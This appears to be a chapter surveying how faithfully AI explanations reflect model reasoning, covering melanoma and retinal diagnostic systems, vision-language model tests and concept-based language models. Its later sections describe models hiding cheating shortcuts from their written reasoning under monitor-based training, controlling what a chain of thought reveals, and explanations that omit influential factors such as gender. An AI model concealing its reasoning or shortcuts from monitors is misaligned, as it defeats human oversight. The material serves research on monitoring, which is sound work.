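A later experiment did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the classifier's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later saw them again with an explanation added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same.

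A gain of 2.8 percentage points on 16 images is less than half an image per dermatologist. That could still matter across many patients, but there is some doubt about the cause because everyone saw the explanations after already judging each lesion once. The researchers cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognizing medical images they have seen before, but it comes from radiology. Showing the explanations first to half of the participants would have addressed the problem better.

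The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain and the earlier one did not. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The classifier was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the clinicians in the earlier study had more to read, some of it doubtful.

Cameras recorded the dermatologists' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one point. When shown only the classifier's diagnosis, they made an average of 14.2 fixations per image if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When also shown explanations, they averaged 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently examined images more closely when they disagreed, and explanations gave them more to look at. The researchers acknowledge that eye tracking can't establish why someone looked at a particular spot. It therefore can't show that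 reading a criterion led anyone to a better diagnosis.

Chanda and colleagues also changed the classifier. The 2024 version could learn only from images with labeled criteria, which limited how well it diagnosed new images. They gave the new version separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria, so that it could also learn from images labeled only with a diagnosis. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training images, and 76.9% on images from a clinic that supplied no training images.

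In the new version, the network computes both the criteria and the diagnosis from shared features, so editing a criterion no longer changes the diagnosis. This version produced the significant gain in doctors' accuracy, but its design provides less assurance than the earlier version's that the criteria reflect the reasons for the diagnosis.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that less faithful explanations help doctors more. They do show why a gain in doctors' accuracy is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose the system prints "gray patterns" and outlines an area. A dermatologist looks there, notices gray she had missed and correctly changes her diagnosis to melanoma. The explanation helped her even if the classifier had relied on the lesion's size. Conversely, a faithful explanation might reveal that a classifier relies on the ruler in a photograph, which would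 be valuable to know but would not help a doctor diagnose that lesion.

### A tissue map of the retina

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyzes optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with near-infrared light, and recommends how urgently a patient should see a specialist.

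The system uses two kinds of network. One kind, a segmentation network, assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes, which include healthy layers, fluid, abnormal tissue and gaps caused by a blink. For its training data, eye doctors labeled the tissues by hand in about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans. This took about as much work as labeling 21 complete scans.

A classification network then receives only the tissue map, not the scan. It chooses one of four recommendations (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and estimates the probabilities of various eye conditions. It was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans. For two conditions, the system measures the volume of the relevant tissue in the map instead of using this network.

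Some parts of a scan are ambiguous even to experts. De Fauw and colleagues therefore trained five copies of each network. Each segmentation network produces a map, each classification network classifies all five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

Each point in a map has one label, so the map can't carry extra information in the difference between a score of 0.95 and one of 0.85. But the version that the classification network receives has about 4.5 million labels, and the shapes and positions of the tissues can contain a lot of information that isn't in their names. This is less of a concern than leakage in a concept score, because a doctor can see the shapes too. The segmentation network also learned only from the doctors' labels, not from diagnoses, so training didn't reward it for adding hidden clues about the diagnosis.

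The researchers tested the system on 997 new patients and took the correct recommendation for each from their later medical records. The system was wrong for 5.5% of them. Working from the same scans, the best two of eight experts were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse than the system. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and notes on the patient, five of them performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

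A network that went straight from scan to recommendation also had an error rate of 5.5%. As with the knee X-rays, the readable step in the middle did not reduce accuracy.

Tests on a different scanner gave the clearest evidence that the recommendations depend on the map. On scans from another manufacturer's device, the segmentation network mislabelled unfamiliar details as extra layers of the retina, and 46.6% of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers retrained this network with 152 additional scans, without changing the classification network, and the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

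### What a doctor can check in the map

A doctor can compare the map with the scan beneath it, tissue by tissue. The system's viewer displays the thickness of each tissue and lets her switch among the five maps. If the maps differ in an area, she knows the scan is ambiguous there.

In one of the paper's examples, an 84-year-old man had geographic atrophy, a loss of retinal tissue that required only a routine referral. The system detected the atrophy but recommended an urgent referral because it also flagged a possible abnormal growth of blood vessels. Its map had labeled bright material under the retina, which may have been left by earlier vessel growth. A doctor who saw the map could decide whether the material was really there and whether it justified an urgent referral. In another example, a weak signal led some of the networks to report a hole in a retina. A doctor who noticed the poor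 image could dismiss that finding.

The doctor can check only the first half of the process this way. The classification network is still a deep network whose reasoning she can't follow, so a strange recommendation based on a correct map would remain unexplained. The segmentation network labels each point using the rest of that slice and the four slices on either side as well as the point itself, so the label "fluid" might partly reflect the surroundings.

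The 2018 study compared the system with doctors but did not test whether doctors made better decisions with the map. Later projects have mostly put the system's output to practical use. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Clinical Trial Recruitment in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2024) used it to search hospital records for patients with geographic atrophy who might join a trial. *Teleophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2022) describes a planned trial of an automated referral system at 24 British optometry practices. *Protocol for a qualitative study to explore acceptability, barriers and facilitators* (2022) identifies that system as the Moorfields-DeepMind algorithm and describes planned interviews with patients and staff about using it.

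Other retinal systems have since reached routine care. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (2026) tested one that assesses whether a patient's disease is active, and found it 83.2% accurate. The system's recommendations matched the clinicians' treatment decisions most often when it could withhold a recommendation in uncertain cases.

### How the two systems compare

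The retinal map is easier to check against the image than the melanoma criteria. A doctor can see whether an area labeled as fluid looks like fluid. It is harder to judge whether a lesion has "gray patterns" when two clinicians who examine the same lesion choose such different criteria. The people who labeled the melanoma criteria also knew the diagnosis.

The retinal system and the 2024 melanoma classifier can reach a diagnosis only through the words or images they output. The melanoma classifier is easier to follow, because a doctor can count the criteria herself. She can't redo the retinal system's final step by hand, except for the two conditions that depend on a measured volume. The 2025 melanoma classifier doesn't have to base its diagnosis on its output in this way, so its faithfulness would need a separate test.

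Both systems use terms that specialists already know, which should reduce misunderstandings. But only the melanoma researchers tested the effect on doctors, and their results suggest that familiar terms work best for people who use them regularly. Even a specialist may take "gray patterns" to mean something slightly different from what the network detects. Neither team asked doctors to predict what its system would do with a new image, which would have tested more directly whether they understood the terms as the system uses them.

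### When the diagnosis is wrong

The greatest danger of a convincing symbol is that it will lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the study with 116 clinicians, agreement with the classifier's wrong diagnoses rose from 63.0% to 67.9% after the criteria appeared. This increase was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out either a small decrease or a rise of 11 percentage points, which would be a serious problem.

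The 63.0% doesn't measure how many clinicians the classifier misled, since doctors may misdiagnose the same lesions without its advice. To find out how many it misled, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026), a review, recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The melanoma researchers had collected unaided diagnoses of the same lesions, but the agreement rates they report don't show how many clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis.

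Wrong advice can have a very large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
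|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to a real product. They also compare right advice with wrong advice, rather than advice with and without reasons, so they don't show whether a list of findings would have helped the radiologists notice the mistakes or made them even less likely to object.

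The evidence on whether explanations help clinicians is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But the review also lists this study among three that it associates with over-reliance or similar biases, which were most likely when explanations seemed highly reassuring or time was short. Explanations may therefore improve decisions on average but still mislead doctors in some cases. *MDEF-AI* (2026) notes that systematic reviews have found that explanations do not consistently increase trust or improve decisions.

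Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found 26 papers on skin cancer systems that explain their diagnoses, but only eight studied how people interact with the explanations. The experiments also use preselected images, whereas in a clinic image quality depends on who takes the image. The thyroid review describes a test in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its help did not improve their decisions about biopsies. Doctors in a clinic may therefore see wrong diagnoses with plausible findings more often than participants in the experiments did.

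## Vision-language models that explain their answers in free text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in ordinary sentences, so it is not limited to a list of criteria or tissues chosen by its designers, as the melanoma and retina systems are. A user can show Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4o a photograph, ask "What sport is this?" and then ask for the reason in the same conversation. The 2016 bird system used one program to choose the species and another to write the sentence. In a vision-language model, a single network produces both the answer and the explanation, so a user might expect it to have access to its own reasons.

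### One stream of words

The model turns the picture and the question into lists of numbers and then writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. If I is the picture, Q the question, a the answer and E the explanation, the probability of the whole reply is

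p(a, E | I, Q) = p(a | I, Q) × p(E | I, Q, a)

When a vision-language model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't affect the answer. The model writes whatever explanation its training has made likely to follow that picture, question and answer. People who explain why a photograph shows rugby tend to mention the ball, so the model is likely to mention it too, whether or not the ball affected its answer.

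Using one network to produce both the answer and the explanation doesn't remove this problem. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that different parts of the network may produce each. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) summarizes a later study by Parcalabescu and Frank, which measured how much the text and the image contributed to answers and explanations. The text contributed more than the image in every task, and the image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. A model may therefore answer mainly from the wording of the question and then fill its explanation with details from the picture. Javadov and colleagues also cite work by Asadi and colleagues in which models described and reasoned about pictures they had not been given.

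Feldhus and Kopf (2025) conclude in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that free-text explanations are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. Researchers therefore have to test them by changing the model's input.

### Editing the picture

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) treats each explanation as a prediction. If a model attributes its answer to a feature of the picture, changing that feature should change the answer.

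The model first answers a question about a picture and is then prompted to explain its answer in five or six sentences, based on the most important visual feature. A separate language model identifies that feature and writes instructions for an image editor, which alters the feature and is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. The original model then answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its new answer. Finally, a language model scores whether the new answer fits the edit and whether the new explanation reflects it, giving 0 or 1 for each. The consistency score is 1 if both scores are 1 and 0 otherwise.

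In one example, a model is shown a ball on a tee and identifies the sport as rugby. Its explanation calls the oval ball the most crucial visual indicator. The editor is then told to replace the oval ball with a round soccer ball. Shown the edited picture, the model still answers "rugby" and again describes the ball as oval, so the consistency score is 0. If the editor made the change correctly, the second explanation also misdescribes the picture. The model probably recognized rugby from something else and then described the ball normally used in rugby, much as the 2016 sentence writer described a swallow as having a red belly when given the wrong species name.

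The procedure can test every feature that an explanation mentions, but Ding and colleagues made one edit per question in their experiments. They chose 120 pictures and questions from OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge.

| Model | New answer fits the edit | New explanation reflects the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 59.9% | 50.3% | 43.5% |
| Pixtral (12B) | 60.5% | 62.2% | 50.4% |
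| InternVL3 (14B) | 60.4% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL (7B) | 65.8% | 62.6% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 74.3% | 67.4% |

Even Gemini 2.5 Flash failed about a third of the tests. In about 7% of its cases (74.3 minus 67.4), the new explanation reflected the edit but the answer did not. Llama more often had the opposite problem. In about 16% of its cases, the answer changed as expected but the explanation didn't reflect the change.

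These figures depend heavily on the language model that writes the edits and judges the replies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4%. With Qwen3-235B it scored 55.5%, about the same as InternVL3 and Qwen 2.5 VL in the table. The choice of image editor mattered much less. Ding and colleagues conclude that testers should use the more powerful language model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top scorer. They report no scores with Qwen3-235B as judge for the other four models, so we can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Flash would still lead with that judge.

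### What a failed edit shows

If the edit worked, the rugby model didn't need the oval ball to reach its answer. A user who believed the explanation would expect a different ball on the tee to change that answer.

It doesn't follow that the ball had no influence. As with a lesion that shows three melanoma criteria when two would do, the answer may have reasons to spare. Suppose the picture also shows tall goalposts, and the model's score for rugby is

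score = 2 × ball + 2 × goalposts − 1

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both, the score is 3, and the logistic formula gives a probability of 0.95. Without the ball, the score is 1 and the probability 0.73. The model still answers "rugby", so it fails the test, although the ball had contributed as much as the goalposts. To find this out, an experimenter would have to remove the ball and the goalposts separately and together, or look at the probabilities as well as the answer.

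A test can also fail because of the editor. The judge's instructions contain the text of the edit and the model's replies, but not the pictures, so if the editor leaves the oval ball in place, a model that correctly reports an oval ball gets a 0.

Passing is ambiguous too. In another example, a model dates a street photograph to the 1950s and cites the cars as its reason. After the editor replaces them with cars from the late 1990s, the model answers "1990s" and passes. But the new cars are strong evidence for a new date, so they might have changed the answer even if the model had originally relied on people's clothes. Covering the old cars would better test whether the first answer depended on them. Edits can also introduce artefacts, such as a strange shadow, or change more than one thing. One of the sample instructions that Ding and colleagues give their edit-writing model turns a male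 firefighter into a woman and his hose into a cello. If the answer then changed, either edit could be the cause.

Ding and colleagues suggest confining edits to a marked area and measuring how much the edited picture differs from the original. A useful control would be to make edits of the same size to features that the explanation doesn't mention. If those edits changed the answer just as often, passing the test would be very weak evidence that the explanation shows the model's reasons.

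Another approach is to ask the model for an explicit decision rule in advance, then check whether it follows that rule. Javadov and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Nemitz and colleagues did this with vision-language models and found that the models systematically broke their own rules.

### When the reader cannot see the picture

A blind person who asks a phone what is in front of her has only the model's words, and can't check a detail such as whether a ball is oval, as a sighted user could. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) develops two scores to help such users decide when to believe an answer.

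The first, visual fidelity, measures whether the explanation accurately describes the picture. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the building has a clock. A second model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of "yes" answers.

The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation favors the chosen answer over the alternatives. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates, for each answer, the probability that it follows from what is left. The score is

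contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer / sum of the probabilities for all answers

In one example, a model is given an afternoon photograph and answers that the time of day is noon. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The shadows do not suggest this, and visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation also doesn't state the time on the clock, so it fits the afternoon almost as well. The probabilities are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and about 0 for morning and dawn, which makes contrastiveness 0.98/1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a clear warning. Three older measures, which use only the text, gave the same explanation scores between 0.88 and 1.

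He and colleagues then showed people questions, answers and explanations without the pictures and asked whether each answer was correct. Thirty people took part in each version of the test. On everyday photographs, also showing the product of the two scores raised the share of correct judgments by 11.1 percentage points and cut the share of cases in which people believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. People did about as well when the screen called the score "AI confidence", so they were responding to the number and not to what it measured.

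The accuracy figures leave out every case in which someone chose "unsure". The participants were online workers who weren't shown the pictures, rather than blind people. The scores worked worst on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Correct answers there scored only 0.06 higher than wrong ones on average, compared with 0.30 on everyday photographs. He and colleagues blame the smaller gap mainly on an answer key that counts some valid answers as wrong.

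Both scores concern the picture and the answer, and neither tests what the model relied on. Visual fidelity, which He and colleagues describe as how "faithfully" an explanation reflects the image, is different from faithfulness to the model's reasons. An explanation could score 1 on both by listing true details that decisively support the answer, even if the model did not use them to make its prediction.

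### Models with half the evidence

Javadov and colleagues asked whether models can recognize when they lack an input that matters. In one of their four tasks, a model names a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster. The researchers gave the model only one of these and asked for its answer, the answer it would give if it also had the other input, and whether what it had was sufficient. They then supplied both inputs and compared the model's answer with the one it had predicted.

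They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the median across the models and the two ways of withholding an input.

| Task | Answers the models expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from a plot summary and a poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of three cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |
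| Whether a function is even or odd, from text and a graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had forecast. In the other two, no answers changed. The film figure is high partly because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change, but it was still 62.9% under a more lenient rule.

For the network and function tasks, a forecast of no change is reasonable because the text and the image contain the same information. The models' forecasts about themselves were still wrong, because the models could not process both versions equally well.

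The models seldom reported that their evidence was insufficient. On films, the median model gave this warning for 11.6% of inputs, and for only 13.9% of the cases in which the missing input would have changed its answer. Javadov and colleagues stress that the warnings were usually right, since the answer changed 77.6% of the time after one. But answers changed 70.1% of the time anyway, so a warning added little information. Warnings were much more informative on the driving questions, where these two rates were 100% and 28.7%.

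The wording of the prompt explains some of the overconfidence. The prompt included a hint that it was normal for the models to repeat their current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two models, the forecast rate of change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, which was still too low.

The driving questions also show that an explanation can identify the relevant evidence even when the model's answer didn't depend on it. People had marked the camera that showed the answer to each question. When a model attributed its answer to one of the two sets of cameras, it named the set with the marked camera 97.3% of the time. Yet in 59.3% of all cases, the model gave the same answer with either set alone.

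### Predicting a model from its explanations

While these tests all look for failures, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on text-only questions.

A typical question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. The model answers and explains its answer. The researchers then take a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Another language model, the predictor, has to guess how the first model will answer for this patient. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. Both times it knows the model's original answer, so an explanation can't help just by restating that answer. The measure is

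gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, so the explanation has removed 30% of the errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped predict its answers. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Perfect scores were impossible because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, whose gain was 35.6%, a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer to each question would have reached 77.8%.

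Among the ten models for which Mayne and colleagues give figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one such case, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

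This study is evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides. But it used short lists of facts with yes-or-no answers, and an explanation of a photograph also has to describe the photograph correctly. The predictors were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much a human reader would learn from the explanations.

### Influences that go unmentioned

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, looked for facts that explanations leave out. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, traits and skills. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

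To measure this more generally, they had a language model rewrite questions to change or remove one fact. They measured the fact's effect as the average shift in the tested model's answers after such an edit, and compared this with how often the model's explanations implied that the fact had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two, which is 1 if the explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence and 0 if there is no relation.

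One medical question describes a young woman who has collapsed, refuses food and insists she is fat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a long-term treatment, and the table shows its results.

| Fact about the patient | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

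The most influential fact never appeared in the explanations. A doctor reading them would check the patient's blood pressure but have no reason to reconsider her mental state.

Some of the hidden influences may be deliberate. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was generally incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, the situation was just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to avoid judging people by social group. That may be good behavior, but the explanations didn't mention that the information about wealth had affected the answers.

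The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Matton and colleagues found scores of 0.56 to 0.75 on questions about social bias and 0.30 to 0.50 on medical questions, so the explanations tended to cite influential facts more often than less influential ones. They tested only 30 questions of each kind, however, and the scores are very uncertain. An explanation that mentions age and skills can help predict many hiring decisions and still conceal the effect of gender. The gain that Mayne and colleagues measured is therefore relevant to a user who wants to anticipate ordinary cases, but an employer who has to rule out discrimination needs to know about the effect of gender that the explanation leaves out.

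Mayne and colleagues looked for concealed bias. In income predictions, changes in sex, race or age didn't make an explanation more likely to mislead, but changes in education and occupation did. They conclude that most failures occurred because it is hard to describe how the important features count. They also object that editing one fact at a time can create cases that make no medical sense, so they used real patients.

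### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanations agree with its behavior, rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs only with each other, not with the process that led to the answer. A faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, but a self-consistent one may still be unfaithful, because a process other than the one it describes could produce the same behavior. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several existing tests on the same 11 language models and five tasks, the tests often disagreed, which would be odd if all of them measured the same property.

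Their own measure gives slightly more information about the model's internal process. It hides random parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "goalposts" matters most for the answer and "ball" for the explanation, the score is low. They call this a measure of self-consistency too, because different processes could produce similar contributions.

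The objection weakens a pass more than a failure. If removing gender from a question doesn't change the answer, an explanation that cited gender was wrong or at least incomplete, whatever happened inside the network. If the answer does change, gender matters, but the explanation may still be wrong about how. Javadov and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to test behavior. That is enough for many users, such as someone who needs to predict correctly what a model will do with the next patient and would have little use for a description of the network's calculations.

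Mayne and colleagues offer some evidence that models' explanations are more than plausible guesses. They replaced each model's explanation with one from an outside model that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation helped predictors equally, their gain should have stayed the same, but it fell in every family of models, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. The models therefore seem to have some knowledge of themselves that an outside model lacks. But the outside models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the original gain, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from a model with no access to the first one's reasons.

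### Reasoning written before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reverses the order of the two factors:

p(E, a | I, Q) = p(E | I, Q) × p(a | I, Q, E)

The answer can now depend on the written reasoning, as a bottleneck model's prediction depends on its concept scores. But the model still receives the picture I and the question Q when it answers, and these form a side channel that bypasses the text. A model can determine its answer from the picture, write reasoning that leads to that answer, and then give the same answer it would have given without the reasoning.

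Experimenters can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by inserting a mistake into it. In Parcalabescu and Frank's example, a model works out 3! as 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, then someone changes the line to 1 × 2 × 3 = 8 and lets the model finish. If it still answers 6, it did not rely on the written reasoning, but perhaps only because the problem was too easy to need any. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that language models need to write down their steps to do sophisticated multi-step reasoning. If so, the text should be most informative on hard problems, where people most need to check it.

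So far, tests have not found that a model's written reasoning describes its reasons much better than an explanation given afterwards. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they gave their predictors the reasoning instead of the explanation. When Javadov and colleagues repeated their experiment with reasoning switched on for two small Gemma models, the gap between forecast and actual changes moved by a median of 0.2 percentage points. They also cite a study of vision-language models by Villegas and colleagues, in which misleading text influenced the answers even when the picture contained enough evidence. This influence was more visible in the written reasoning of some types of model than others.

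### Training that changes what a model writes

Developers want to use a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, such as passing a programming test without solving the problem. They could also train the model not to cheat by penalizing it whenever it writes about cheating, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that such training might make the reasoning reflect the model's decisions less faithfully.

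Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 tasks and mentions it in 80 of them. Its developers then penalize it for every shortcut it mentions, and the number of mentions falls to 20. The model may have stopped taking 60 of the shortcuts, or it may still take all 100 and leave 80 unmentioned instead of 20. The penalty is equally low in both cases, and a developer who judged the training by the written reasoning alone couldn't tell them apart.

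Even without such a penalty, a model might learn to control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little of this ability. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also from OpenAI, had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this ability.

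Wang and colleagues also studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models get better at this as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes to the network's design help further. When a model needs fewer written steps, people have less of its reasoning to read. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also collects evidence of the link with initial training and asks all leading AI companies to publish how the two are related in their own models.

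Training can also make reasoning more useful for monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports on a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's own output, a measure of how informative it is about that output. The method needs no labels and no judge of what the reasoning should contain, so it can't teach the model to fool a judge. It was tried on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, one of them because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all of them. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe replies easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

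High mutual information doesn't by itself make the reasoning the cause of the answer, since the same hidden calculation could produce both.

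## A language model that reports the concepts behind its output

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, lists the concepts that added most to the scores of the words it chose, rather than writing out an explanation of its answers. For a match report, the list might start with "football". Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), presents it as the first model whose every generated token can be traced to the input, to concepts people understand and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

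The design is based on the bottleneck models for birds and X-rays. A model that generates text needs far more information than a list of named concepts can hold. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues therefore added unnamed concepts to bottlenecks for generative models, with a training penalty to stop these from duplicating the named ones. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe a similar language model, CB-LLM, with an unnamed side channel from which training removes information about the named concepts. They think such designs perform better, but that their explanations match their calculations less closely.

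### From 44 million passages to 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs first needed a list of concepts broad enough to cover web pages, science, mathematics and code. Its researchers split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags per chunk on average, producing about 14 million different tags. The tags for a passage about finding rare Pokémon included "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

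A program then sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 groups, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral rated how well the tags in each group fitted together, and the researchers dropped about 17,000 groups with low ratings. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had just over 33,600 concepts. They added about 126 labels, mostly for tone, which brought the list to 33,732.

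Finally, they trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and used it to label about 11 billion chunks. The labels are rough, with an average relevance of 2.94 on chunks held back from training, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 2 means a weak connection and 3 a moderate one. Mistral, which had also written the tags and names, again rated the relevance. In checks of the earlier steps, people gave ratings about 0.4 higher than Mistral's.

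### A concept layer before the word scores

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in tokens that have been replaced by a mask. It writes text in blocks of 64 masked positions, and at each step it fills in the position where its prediction has the highest confidence.

For each position, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model would calculate the score of every possible token directly from h. Steerling-8B has a concept layer in between, which splits h into three parts:

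h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from h, and a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers fixed after training. The first part is the sum of activation × direction over the named concepts. The second is the same sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which nobody gave a meaning in advance. The remainder is what is left of h after subtracting both sums. To keep the explanation short, the finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

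A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's own list of weights. Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the word "goal" has the weights (1, 0.5). The score is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The same multiplication works on each part separately:

| Part of h | Activation × direction | Added to the score of "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| "football" (named) | 0.9 × (2, 0) = (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| "injury" (named) | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.25 |
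| An unnamed concept | 0.8 × (1, 1) = (0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 |
| Remainder | (0.4, 0.7) | 0.75 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4 |

To explain a longer passage, the program adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk and lists the largest.

### Why the sum always comes out right

The contributions would add up exactly with any concepts, because the remainder is defined as h minus everything else. If we replace the direction for "football" with an arbitrary one, (−1, 3), the concept adds 0.45 to the score, the remainder becomes (3.1, −2) and adds 2.1, and the total is still 4. Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that, with the remainder included, the layer passes on h unchanged. As with the label-free image classifiers that worked with random strings, a correct total doesn't show that the names mean anything.

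The remainder also affects what happens when someone edits a concept. If they set the activation of "football" to 0 and keep the other parts fixed, the score of "goal" falls from 4 to 2.2. If the program recalculated the remainder after the edit, the remainder would increase by 1.8 and the score would stay at 4.

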